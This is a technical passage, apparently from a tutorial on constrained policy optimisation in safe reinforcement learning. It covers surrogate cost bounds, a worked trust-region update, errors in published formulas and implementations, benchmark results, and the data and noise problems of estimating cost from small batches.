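| 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.325 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

The error is $(q-0.5)^2$, so doubling the change in $q$ quadruples the error. At $q=0.2$, the predicted cost is negative, which is impossible. The whole error comes from using 0.5 as the frequency of the middle state in the last term. The new policy would reach that state with probability $q$, and using $q$ instead gives exactly $q^2$.

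The prediction also has the right slope at the current policy, and this holds in general. A small change of policy changes both the actions the agent takes and the states it visits, and the surrogate leaves out the change in visits. The effect of that change on the cost depends on the average advantage in those states, which is zero for the current policy and close to zero for any policy near it. The omitted effect is therefore the product of two small quantities, so it doesn't alter the slope. Schulman and colleagues point out that a small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the real return, but this doesn't establish how small the step has to be.

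Even a small step can break the limit. If the limit in the example were 0.3, the surrogate would allow $q=0.55$, which is within a trust region of $\delta=0.01$, but the true cost there is 0.3025.

### How far over the limit one update can go

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on this error. The bound measures how much two policies differ in a state by their *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If a policy chooses between two actions and the probability of one rises from 50% to 57%, the total variation is 0.07.

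Total variation measures how much probability moves, which can be very different from how large the ratios are. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give two examples. Raising the probability of a rare action from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100 but moves less than 0.001 of the probability. Lowering the probability of a common action from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of about 0.81, much closer to 1, but moves 0.19.

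Write $D_{TV}$ for the total variation averaged over the states that the current policy visits. The bound is

$$J_C(\pi')\le L_C(\pi')+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{TV}.$$

The new policy's actions have an average cost advantage in each state, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value of this average over all states. In the two-step example with $q=0.57$, $\epsilon_C$ is 0.07, which comes from the middle state.

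The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective number of steps, which is 200 at a discount factor of 0.995. It enters the bound twice. In the surrogate, it turns an average per step into a total. It also appears in the part of the proof that limits how much the states visited by the two policies can differ. Each time the new policy acts differently, the agent may reach a state the old policy would not have reached, and in the worst case it stays off the old policy's path for the rest of the run. The total difference between $d^{\pi'}$ and $d^\pi$ is therefore at most $2\gamma D_{TV}/(1-\gamma)$.

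The 2015 bound behind TRPO used the largest divergence in any state, which an agent cannot measure from samples because it never visits most states. The 2017 bound uses the average divergence, which TRPO and CPO limit in practice.

The trust region limits KL divergence rather than total variation, but Pinsker's inequality guarantees that total variation in any state is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so if the KL divergence averaged over states is at most $\delta$, the average total variation is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. For $\delta=0.01$ this bound is 0.071, almost exactly the total variation of the change from 50% to 57%, so the bound is nearly tight in this case.

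The update keeps $L_C(\pi')$ at or below $d$. Substituting this and Pinsker's inequality into the bound gives the worst-case cost return after one update:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The matching formula for reward bounds how much return one update can lose. It assumes that the update could leave the policy unchanged, so it applies only when the current policy already satisfies the constraint.

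### Testing the guarantee on the published settings

With Achiam and colleagues' settings of $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$, the added term is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.01, the guarantee allows a cost return of 66 on the ant and humanoid Circle tasks, where the limit is 10. If it is 0.07, as in the two-step example, the cost return can exceed the limit by nearly 400. An agent that was unsafe on every step for ever would have a cost return of only 200, so the guarantee would not rule out any policy.

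Most of this comes from the discount factor. At 0.99 the multiplier would be 1,400, and at 0.9 it would be 13. The bounds for Canary contain the same factor, and Tangri and Calliess note that these bounds loosen as the discount factor approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match. They also note that their bounds, like CPO's, leave out any error in estimating the advantages from samples.

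Smaller steps would tighten the guarantee, but holding the excess to 1 with $\epsilon_C$ at 0.01 requires a $\delta$ about 3,200 times smaller, which makes each step about 56 times shorter. One update could then move the two-action policy from 50% to 50.13%, instead of to 57%. This calculation somewhat overstates the reduction needed, because $\epsilon_C$ usually shrinks along with the step. If it shrinks in proportion, steps about 7.5 times shorter are enough. But $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over every state, including ones the agent has never seen, so nobody can confirm its value from the data.

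Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would guarantee a feasible policy every time, given a feasible starting policy. It adds divergence penalties to both the cost constraint and the objective. They did not use it because the penalties are so large at discount factors near 1 that training would be very slow.

(Some papers multiply every return by $1-\gamma$, which turns totals into averages per step, and their version of the bound has only one factor of $1-\gamma$ underneath. The guarantee is no stronger. A limit of 10 becomes 0.05 per step and the excess of 56 becomes 0.28, which is still more than five times the limit.)

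The guarantee describes a worst case in which every change in the agent's path leads somewhere bad. Actual results were much better on the point agent's Circle and Gather tasks, where CPO held the constrained cost almost exactly at the limit. This is evidence that the surrogate was accurate over steps of this size on these tasks. The theorem alone gives little reason to expect the same accuracy on other tasks, and in Chemingui and colleagues' later tests CPO's average cost did exceed the limit.

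### What the method needs to know

The surrogates suit problems in which people can observe reward and cost but cannot calculate them. To compute one, an algorithm needs the states and actions from runs of the current policy, the reward and cost at each step, and the probabilities of those actions under the current and new policies. The first two are recorded during the runs, and the algorithm gets the probabilities from the policies' neural networks, which it already has.

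Unlike the linear program for small problems, the surrogate doesn't need $P$, because it reuses the states already recorded.

The environment doesn't have to be smooth either. In Gather, the cost of hitting a bomb jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope with respect to the agent's position is zero almost everywhere and an algorithm can't use it to work out which way to move. The surrogate's slope comes from the policy's probabilities, which change gradually even when the cost doesn't. The cost could also come from a bumper switch, or from a person watching the robot and pressing a button.

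The algorithm can use one batch of data to predict the reward and every cost for any number of candidate policies without running them. This is useful when an update has to test several step lengths before accepting one. However, the predictions depend on having enough samples, and they provide little information about states the current policy rarely visits.

The surrogate predicts the recorded cost, so it can't correct for errors in the recording. If a robot's sensor misses half of its collisions, both the recorded cost and the predictions based on it will be half the true cost. A policy that appears to be exactly at a limit of 10 collisions will really have 20. More data would make the prediction more precise but wouldn't remove this error.

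Cost estimates can also be too low when the records are correct, because the algorithm has to learn the value of each state from limited data. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this with MICE, a method that adds an "intrinsic" cost to the recorded one and limits the sum, using either CPO or a Lagrangian method for the update. This can offset underestimation, but the designer would still get no warning about broken vases if they were never counted as a cost.

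### Limits on whole episodes

The theory above applies to discounted cost over an endless run. Many benchmarks instead limit the undiscounted total over an episode of fixed length, such as Safety Gym's limit of 25 over 1,000 steps. At a discount factor of 0.995, an extra cost of 0.01 on every step adds 10 to the undiscounted total over such an episode but only about 2 to the discounted one.

Mixing discounted and undiscounted costs can be dangerous. Suppose a policy has an undiscounted total cost of 20, and an algorithm adds a discounted prediction of the change to it. The algorithm will accept a predicted rise of 5. If the extra cost is spread evenly over the episode, the true rise is about 25, and the new total is 45. Setting the discount factor to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because $1/(1-\gamma)$ is then infinite.

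*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared the surrogate's predictions with the actual change in an episode's total cost. The errors were larger than the change itself, so predicting no change would have been more accurate, even in a very simple environment where cost depended only on the agent's position along a line.

Their replacement drops advantages and uses the slope of the episode's total cost directly. If an update changes the policy's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta\theta$, the predicted cost is

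$$\hat J_C(\theta+\Delta\theta)=J_C(\theta)+\Delta\theta^{\top}\nabla_\theta J_C(\theta).$$

CGPO calculates the slope by tracing the effect of each parameter through every step of a simulated episode. This needs a *differentiable* simulator, one that can compute how a small change in an action would alter the next state. The prediction error is at most half the curvature of the cost return times the squared length of the step, so CGPO restricts that length. It shortens its steps when its reward predictions are inaccurate or when the policy is so close to the cost limit that a prediction error could carry it over.

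Dai and colleagues compared CGPO with other methods on four simulated control tasks, with five runs each. SHAC-Lag, like CGPO, uses slopes from the simulator, but it handles cost with a Lagrangian method. The violation columns show the share of updates near the limit that exceeded it.

| Task | CGPO: steps to converge | CPO | SHAC-Lag | CGPO: violations | CPO | SHAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
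| CartPole | 1.8 million | 6.7 million | 2.3 million | 4% | 6% | 46% |
| Reacher | 1.2 million | 2.0 million | 3.0 million | 14% | 31% | 51% |
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 million | 5.8 million | 3.2 million | 7% | – | 66% |
| Ant | 8.5 million | 16.9 million | 16.7 million | 6% | 25% | 58% |

CGPO was faster than either rival and broke the limit less often on every task, though CPO has no violation figure on HalfCheetah because it never found the best feasible policy there. SHAC-Lag's results suggest that gradients from the simulator alone don't keep a policy within its limit, and that how CGPO predicts and constrains cost also matters.

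But CGPO loses much of the surrogates' appeal because it needs a differentiable simulator, or a learned model of the environment in its place. Its predictions were noticeably worse on HalfCheetah, where the simulated physics is less smooth. Dai and colleagues got it to work with a learned model on two tasks that were not differentiable, though this took extra time and computation.

It is also possible to fix the mismatch without a simulator. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *e-COP*, proved a version of the performance difference identity for episodes of fixed length $H$ with no discounting:

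$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[A_{C,h}^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The advantage now depends on the step $h$ as well as the state, because an agent with 10 steps left can incur much less cost than one with 900 left. The best policy generally depends on the time left too. On Safety Gym tasks, the researchers' algorithm matched or beat versions of CPO and other methods that they had adapted to fixed-length episodes.

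Even without a discount, the guarantee is too loose to be useful for long episodes. Qi and colleagues derived a bound for text written by a language model, where each step adds a token (a word or part of one). Their bound grows with $T(T-1)$ for a text of $T$ tokens. In the two-step example, a bound of this form is only four times the true error. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated the same kind of bound in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token, it allows an error of 1,677 on a task where the largest possible reward is 1. The best of their tighter bounds is still between 4 and 8 at these settings.

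Some recent methods keep discounting costs and convert the limit to match. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) does this because its estimates of future cost are discounted while its limit on an episode is not. The conversion depends on when costs occur. If they are spread evenly, an undiscounted limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes a discounted limit of about 5. A policy could meet this limit by acting safely for 690 steps and unsafely on each of the last 310, which would give an undiscounted total more than twelve times the original limit.

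Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, estimate the plain total cost of an episode when training runs many copies of a simulation at once and updates the policy after only a short stretch of each. They start groups of copies at different points in the episode so that one batch covers all of it. With stretches of 50 steps, 20 groups cover a 1,000-step episode, and the sum of the groups' average costs estimates the total. The current policy chose every action in the batch, but earlier policies determined where most of the stretches began. Lim and Yoo therefore reweight the starting states and keep the estimate below the limit by a margin that allows for the remaining error. The resulting estimate of the current policy's cost is on the same scale as the limit, but the algorithm still has to predict how the next update will change that cost.

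## Computing one policy update

The surrogates predict the reward and cost of any policy close to the current one. CPO still has to find the best of these policies that meets the limit. A policy network has thousands of parameters, too many for trial and error, so CPO replaces the search with a simpler problem that a formula can solve. One update goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of episodes.
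2. From the batch, estimate the reward gradient $g$, the cost gradient $b$, the curvature $H$ of the KL divergence, and the gap $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ between the current cost return and the limit.
3. Solve the simpler problem for a change in the parameters, $x=\theta-\theta_k$. If no change within the trust region would meet the limit, take a recovery step, which only lowers cost.
4. Test the change on the batch, and shorten it until it passes.
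5. Collect a new batch with the new policy.

### The simpler problem

Over a short distance the surrogates are almost straight lines, so CPO keeps only their slopes. A change $x$ in the parameters alters the predicted reward return by $g^{\top}x$ and the predicted cost return by $b^{\top}x$. The KL divergence is zero at the current policy and never negative, so its slope there is zero too, and the first term that matters is quadratic. The problem becomes

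$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\le\delta.$$

The current policy is below the cost limit if $c$ is negative and over it if $c$ is positive. The second condition confines $x$ to an ellipsoid around the current policy, and the cost limit is a flat boundary that may cut through this ellipsoid. CPO searches for the point in the ellipsoid, on the permitted side of the boundary, that lies furthest in the direction of $g$.

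The matrix $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter, measures how much a change in the parameters changes the policy's behaviour. For the earlier policy with two actions and one parameter, $H$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first action. At $\theta=0$, $H$ is 0.25, and a $\delta$ of 0.01 allows $\theta$ to move by 0.28. At $\theta=6$, where the same change in $\theta$ has much less effect on behaviour, $H$ is 0.0025 and $\theta$ can move by 2.8.

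The algorithm estimates $b$ with the policy gradient formula, using cost advantages in place of reward advantages. Achiam and colleagues computed advantages by blending recorded costs with a value network's predictions. They found that relying on recorded costs alone made $b$ far too large for the ant and the humanoid, and the agents took unsafe steps. This can happen when a policy is over the limit, because with too large a $b$ the algorithm overestimates how much cost a small correction will remove.

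### Solving for the step

The standard approach gives each condition a multiplier, $\lambda$ for the trust region and $\nu$ for the cost limit, and subtracts the weighted conditions from the objective:

$$g^{\top}x-\nu\,(c+b^{\top}x)-\lambda\big(\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx-\delta\big).$$

For fixed multipliers, setting the derivative to zero gives the best step,

$$x=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g-\nu b).$$

The step follows the reward gradient minus $\nu$ times the cost gradient. So $\nu$ plays the part of the penalty weight that a designer would otherwise have to guess, while $\lambda$ sets the length. Only these two numbers are still unknown, however many parameters the network has. Putting the step back into the expression gives the *dual* function,

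$$D(\lambda,\nu)=\frac{q-2\nu r+\nu^2s}{2\lambda}-\nu c+\lambda\delta,$$

where $q=g^{\top}H^{-1}g$, $r=g^{\top}H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^{\top}H^{-1}b$. For any $\lambda>0$ and $\nu\ge0$, no permitted step can gain more predicted reward than $D$. If some step satisfies both conditions with room to spare, the lowest value of $D$ equals the best possible gain, and the multipliers that produce it give the best step.

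CPO first considers the step it would take without a cost limit, which has $\nu=0$ and $\lambda=\sqrt{q/(2\delta)}$. If that step meets the limit, the limit is irrelevant to this update and CPO behaves exactly like TRPO. If it doesn't, but other steps in the trust region do, the best step ends exactly on the limit, with

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}},\qquad \nu=\frac{r+\lambda c}{s}.$$

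In the fraction under the root, $c^2/s$ is the part of the trust region's $2\delta$ allowance that the shortest step to the boundary uses. CPO uses the rest to move along the part of the reward gradient that leaves cost unchanged, whose squared size is $q-r^2/s$. If $c$ is positive and $c^2/s$ is more than $2\delta$, no step in the trust region meets the limit.

With several cost limits, each has its own $\nu$, and a numerical solver has to find the multipliers. The 2017 experiments used one limit per task, so the formulas were enough.

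Recomputing $\lambda$ at every update helps even without a cost limit. An older method, the natural policy gradient, moves in the direction $H^{-1}g$ with a fixed $\lambda$. When Schulman and colleagues compared it with TRPO, the older method did well on two easier control problems but never learned to hop or walk forwards, even with the best $\lambda$ from the range they tried.

### A worked example

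Suppose a policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix, $\delta=0.01$, $g=(2,1)$ and $b=(1,0)$. Increasing the first parameter raises both reward and cost, while increasing the second raises only reward. The trust region is a circle of radius $\sqrt{0.02}$, about 0.141. These values give $q=5$, $r=2$ and $s=1$.

Suppose the policy's cost is 0.05 below its limit, so $c=-0.05$. Without the cost limit, the best step is $(0.126, 0.063)$, which gains 0.316 in predicted reward but adds 0.126 to cost, more than twice the 0.05 allowed. With the limit, the formulas give $\lambda\approx7.56$ and $\nu\approx1.62$, and the step becomes $(0.05, 0.132)$. Cost then rises by exactly 0.05, and the predicted gain falls to 0.232.

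Shortening the unconstrained step until it met the limit would give $(0.05, 0.025)$ and a gain of 0.125. CPO achieves nearly twice the gain for the same cost because it changes the step's direction, putting most of the movement into the parameter that doesn't affect cost.

The multipliers also act as prices. A $\nu$ of 1.62 means that raising the limit by 0.01 would add about 0.016 to the predicted gain. The price goes up as the policy runs out of room:

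| Gap $c$ | Step | $\lambda$ | $\nu$ | Change in cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | (0.126, 0.063) | 15.8 | 0 | +0.126 | +0.316 |
| −0.05 | (0.05, 0.132) | 7.56 | 1.62 | +0.05 | +0.232 |
| 0 | (0, 0.141) | 7.07 | 2 | 0 | +0.141 |
| 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 10 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | (−0.141, 0) | – | – | −0.141 | −0.283 |

At a gap of 0.1, the policy is over its limit, but an ordinary update can still bring it back within the limit. Of the updates that would do so, CPO picks the one that loses the least reward.

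At 0.2, nothing in the trust region meets the limit, and CPO takes the recovery step,

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, which extends CPO to several agents, describes this as a TRPO step on the cost surrogate (the 2021 paper uses the same formula). The step reduces predicted cost as much as the trust region allows, regardless of the effect on reward. Here it removes 0.141 and leaves an excess of 0.059, so the policy needs another update. If the gradients stay the same, that update can be an ordinary one, $(-0.059, 0.129)$, which reaches the limit and gains about 0.012 in predicted reward.

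Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery direction by continuity. As the gap grows, the set of feasible steps shrinks until, at 0.141 in this example, only the recovery step is left.

Dai and colleagues divide the problem into the same cases in CGPO. Their method limits the length of the step, so its trust region is always round, as it is here.

### Avoiding the full matrix

The policy network for the 2017 humanoid has about 9,000 parameters, so $H$ has about 81 million entries, and inverting it at every update would be far too slow. CPO follows TRPO in using the *conjugate gradient* method, which finds $y=H^{-1}g$ by solving $Hy=g$ without constructing $H$.

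The method starts with $y=0$ and moves along $g$ by the amount that helps most. It then computes the remaining difference, $g-Hy$, and uses it to choose the next direction, adjusted so that the next move doesn't undo progress along earlier directions. Each round needs only the product of $H$ with one vector, which takes about as much computation as one gradient. To compute it, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the parameters would alter the network's outputs, weights each alteration by its effect on the KL divergence, and passes the result back through the network.

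In exact arithmetic, the method could need as many rounds as there are parameters. Schulman and colleagues found that using more than ten did not speed up learning. Ten rounds on the full batch would take over 90% of the computing time, so they estimated $H$ from a tenth of the batch, which hardly affected the quality of the step. CPO runs the method twice, once for $g$ and once for $b$, and a few multiplications then give $q$, $r$ and $s$.

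### Testing the step before taking it

The solution is exact for the simpler problem, but the real surrogates aren't linear and the KL divergence isn't exactly quadratic. If the two-action policy is at $\theta=6$ and the gradient points towards smaller $\theta$, the longest permitted step takes $\theta$ down to 3.15 and the probability of the first action from 99.8% to 95.9%. Under the quadratic approximation, the KL divergence of this change is 0.01, but the true value is 0.077, nearly eight times the limit.

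CPO therefore uses the recorded batch to compute the surrogates and the KL divergence for the full step. If any test fails, it shortens the step and tests again. In the two-action case, shortening the step by a fifth three times reduces the divergence to 0.007. TRPO has the same safeguard, and Schulman and colleagues report that without it the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

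OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, shows one way to write the tests. Its CPO routine tries up to 20 step lengths, each 80% of the last. An accepted step must keep the KL divergence within $\delta$. If the current policy is under the cost limit, the step also must not lower predicted reward or raise predicted cost by more than the remaining margin. If the current policy is over the limit, the only other requirement is that predicted cost does not rise, so the new policy can pass the tests and still be over the limit. If all 20 lengths fail, the routine leaves the policy unchanged.

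These tests reuse the batch that produced the step, so they can't detect errors in that batch. They also can't detect the surrogate's error, so a policy can pass and still slightly exceed its limit, as in the earlier two-step example.

### Errors in the published formulas

The 2017 CPO paper is inconsistent about a factor of ½. The main text limits $\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx$ to $\delta$, as above, but the appendix that derives the solution limits $x^{\top}Hx$ to $\delta$. Its formulas therefore have $\delta$ where the ones here have $2\delta$, and copying them unchanged halves the permitted KL divergence. In the worked example with $c=-0.05$, the step shrinks to $(0.05, 0.087)$ and the gain to 0.187. With $c=0.12$, the algorithm would take a recovery step even though an ordinary step could reach the cost limit. The dual in the main text has a related error in its last term, which contains $\lambda\delta/2$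 where the problem as stated requires $\lambda\delta$. *ACPO* (2023), which adapts CPO to long-run average reward and cost, keeps the ½ when it derives the recovery step.

The appendix also minimises $g^{\top}x$ instead of maximising it, which reverses the sign of $r$. OmniSafe's documented routine corrects the factor of ½ but combines the appendix's formula for $\nu$ with a gradient that points towards higher reward. On the worked example with $c=-0.05$, it sets $\nu$ to 0 and returns the unconstrained step. The backward search then shortens this step to $(0.041, 0.021)$, for a gain of 0.104, less than half the gain CPO should achieve. With $c=0.1$, every step length raises the cost, so the routine rejects them all and the policy stays over its limit.

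The terms $b^{\top}x$ and $c$ must also be on the same scale, whereas doubling $g$ doubles both multipliers and leaves the step unchanged. OmniSafe's routine measures $c$ as a total per episode and $b$ as an average per step, without converting between them. In a 1,000-step episode, a change that adds 10 to the total cost therefore appears as a rise of 0.01, and would pass the test even if the policy had room for only 5. Benchmark results for "CPO" can thus depend on which implementation the researchers used.

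### The 2017 comparison

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on Circle with the point agent, the ant and the humanoid, and on Gather with the point agent and the ant. Every policy network had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. They repeated each experiment five times for the point agent and ten times for the ant and the humanoid.

They compared CPO with TRPO and with a Lagrangian method they called primal-dual optimisation, or PDO. PDO used the same kind of trust region, the same backward search and the same combined direction, $H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$. But instead of solving for $\nu$ afresh, it carried the old value over and adjusted it a little:

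$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\nu_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

Achiam and colleagues tried two values of the learning rate $\alpha$ and reported results for the better one, 0.01. At that rate, a policy that exceeds its limit by 10 raises $\nu$ by only 0.1 per update.

TRPO's policies broke the limit on both Gather and Circle. CPO brought cost close to the limit for the ant and the humanoid too, though not as exactly as for the point agent. PDO usually ended up within the limit, but during training its cost often went well above or below it. On the ant's Circle task, PDO came close to meeting the limit until around the 350th update, when the ant learned to run. Cost then jumped, because the weight needed to restrain a running ant was much higher and $\nu$ took time to reach it. CPO's returns were generally no worse than PDO's, so it didn't give up reward to control cost better.

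PDO normally started with $\nu=0$. Achiam and colleagues also started $\nu$ at 1,000 for the point agent, which kept cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the return. This was a severe test because $\nu$ would have taken at least 20,000 updates to reach zero on the point agent's Circle task. The limit there was 5 and cost could not be negative, so $\nu$ could fall by at most 0.05 per update. A more moderate starting weight might have worked better, as might a learning rule that reacts faster to a sudden rise in cost.

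Later benchmarks reversed some of these findings. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the 2017 results but added that CPO did poorly on Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods.

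## Collecting enough data for each update

CPO computes every number in its update, including the gap $c$ and the gradients $g$ and $b$, from one batch of experience. After the update, it discards the batch and runs the new policy to collect another. Methods that work this way, called *on-policy* methods, use a great deal of data.

### Why a batch serves only one update

After an update, the old batch is out of date because its episodes measure the old policy's cost, whereas the next update depends on the gap between the new policy's cost and the limit. The surrogates also become less accurate with each further update from the same batch. In the earlier two-step example, the prediction error was 0.005 after one update. A second update of the same size would raise it to about 0.02, and four in total would raise it to nearly 0.08.

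The value networks keep their parameters from one update to the next, so some information from earlier data carries over. The algorithm must estimate the cost and the gradients afresh for each update.

Each update also moves the policy only a short way. With a trust region of $\delta=0.01$, a policy that picks between two actions at random needs about ten updates before it picks one of them 99% of the time in every state, even if each update goes the full distance in the right direction. A network can learn many such preferences at once, but because the data is noisy, updates often don't go in the right direction.

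### How much data researchers use

Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 or 100,000 steps for each update. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 for Safety Gym's two simpler robots, Point and Car, and 60,000 for the four-legged Doggo. The number of episodes in a batch varied far more, because episodes are much longer in some tasks than in others. The last column assumes every episode runs to its full length.

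| Experiment | Steps per update | Steps per episode | Episodes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, point agent, Gather | 50,000 | 15 | 3,333 |
| 2017, point agent, Circle | 50,000 | 50–65 | 769–1,000 |
| 2017, ant, both tasks | 100,000 | 500 | 200 |
| 2017, humanoid, Circle | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Safety Gym, Point and Car | 30,000 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Safety Gym, Doggo | 60,000 | 1,000 | 60 |

Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, or about 333 updates, and Doggo for 100 million, or about 1,667 updates. A real robot taking 20 actions a second, without stopping for charging or repairs, would need 5.8 days for 10 million steps and 58 days for 100 million. In the 2017 experiments, the ant trained with the Lagrangian method took about 350 updates to learn to run. That is 35 million steps, or 20 days at the same speed.

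In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wanted methods suited to self-driving cars and objected that Safety Gym's on-policy algorithms need tens of millions of interactions. On-policy experiments still use numbers of that order. Those in *SB-TRPO* used 20 million steps, in 1,000 updates of 20,000 steps each, and those in *CORE-RL* (2026) used 10 million, in 500 updates of the same size. When Chemingui and colleagues trained SteinGate for 10 million steps, each update had just 16 episodes of cost data on the Goal tasks and 40 on the Circle tasks.

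In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each diabetes controller trained on a single simulated patient for 5 million steps, with 2,048 steps per update. If the controller made a decision every five minutes, its training would cover more than 47 years of simulated time.

Some other methods use less data. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on off-policy algorithms, which learn repeatedly from stored experience, and treats 3 million steps as an enlarged budget. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) trained the simulated ant, cheetah and hopper for 1 million steps each and the humanoid for 3 million.

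Collecting millions of steps is practical when a simulator is fast, but some simulators are slow. The simulator in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) takes seconds to run an episode, which consists of a single decision. At five seconds each, 10 million decisions would take one machine about 19 months.

### Noise in the measured cost

A batch of 30,000 steps sounds like plenty, but the limit applies to the total cost of an episode, and the batch contains only 30 totals. Suppose that these totals have a standard deviation of 40, a figure chosen for illustration. The standard error of their average is then

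$$\frac{40}{\sqrt{30}}\approx7.3,$$

which is 29% of Safety Gym's limit of 25.

CPO treats the measured average cost as exact. Suppose the limit is 25 and a policy's true cost is also 25, but the batch average is 18. CPO then calculates that the cost can rise by 7, and may choose an update that takes the true cost to 32. The next batch will probably show that the new policy is over the limit, but with this much noise, a policy whose true cost is 32 appears to be within the limit in about one batch out of six.

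A designer who wanted to be 95% sure that the policy is feasible would have to require a measured average cost of 13 or less, which would leave nearly half of the allowed cost unused.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes. Reducing it to 1 takes 1,600 episodes, or 1.6 million steps, for each update. A budget of 10 million steps would then allow only six updates, which is far too few because each one can move the policy only a short way. Keeping all 333 updates would take 533 million steps.

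The 2017 point agent had much more precise cost estimates. Its Gather task had a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode on average. If hitting a bomb is a rare and roughly independent event, the number per episode has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Over 3,333 episodes, this gives a standard error of about 0.0055, or about 5% of the limit. This may partly explain why CPO held the point agent's cost so close to the limit but did worse on Safety Gym.

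It can't be the whole reason, because Lagrangian methods came much closer to the limit on Safety Gym with batches of the same size. But those methods may also be less sensitive to noise, because their penalty weight changes only a little after each batch and errors from different batches partly cancel.

Chemingui and colleagues tested how batch size affects their method by training it on CarGoal1 with 8, 16 and 32 episodes per update. They report that its safety did not depend on the larger batches. They also point out that the comparison changes both batch size and the number of updates, because larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of steps.

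### Events too rare for the batch

The estimates are worst when most of the cost comes from a few bad episodes. The earlier rare-disaster policy, for example, costs 1,000 in 2% of episodes and averages 20. In a batch of 30 episodes, the measured average is 0 if there are no disasters, 33 if there is one and 67 if there are two, so it is never close to 20. About 55% of batches contain no disaster, and CPO would respond to these as if the policy incurred no cost. After any other batch, it would respond as if the policy had exceeded the limit.

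If an accident happens once in 1,000 episodes, the chance that a batch of 30 contains none is $0.999^{30}$, or 97%. The cost gradient from a batch without the accident has no information about it, so the update may make the accident more likely without any sign of this in the data. Over a run of 10 million steps, an agent with this accident rate would have about ten accidents, nearly all in different batches.

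When a batch of 30 episodes does include one accident, the estimated accident rate is 1 in 30, about 33 times the true rate of roughly 1 in 1,000. The gradient also attributes the accident to many actions in that episode that had nothing to do with it, and the batch contains no other accidents to correct this.

Raising the cost of an accident doesn't solve the problem. If each accident has a cost of 10,000, the average cost is 10 per episode, which is large enough to matter when compared with the limit. But the standard deviation is about 316, so estimating the average with a standard error of 1 would take about 100,000 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, one update would need 100 million steps, as many as Doggo's entire training took.

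An absence of accidents is also weak evidence of safety. If the accident rate is $r$, the probability of $n$ episodes in a row without an accident is $(1-r)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 accident-free episodes, because that is how many it takes for this probability to fall to 5% when $r=0.001$. No policy lasts that long during training, because CPO replaces it after 30 episodes. The tester can't simply add together episodes from different policies, since a safe record under one policy is little evidence about another. For this reason, *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* gives a separate bound on the violation rate of each trained policy.

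### Working out which actions caused the cost

Estimating the cost gradient requires an advantage for every recorded action, which means separating the action's effect on cost from everything else that affected it. Suppose one action raises the expected cost by 0.1, and each of the next 100 steps has a 10% chance of costing 1 whatever the agent did earlier. The total cost recorded after the action then has a standard deviation of 3. Even after averaging 900 recordings of the action, the noise is still as large as the effect.

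A value network can remove most of this noise. Instead of adding up everything that followed, the algorithm looks at one step and uses the network to predict the rest:

$$e_t=C_t+\gamma V_C(s_{t+1})-V_C(s_t).$$

This keeps random variation over the next 100 steps out of the estimate, but errors in the network now affect it. If the network gives the same value to a state just in front of a wall and a state in open ground, the estimate won't reflect the danger of driving towards the wall. Collecting more episodes doesn't remove this error unless the network also improves.

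The usual compromise, *generalised advantage estimation*, adds up the one-step estimates with decreasing weights:

$$\hat A_t=e_t+(\gamma\kappa)\,e_{t+1}+(\gamma\kappa)^2e_{t+2}+\cdots$$

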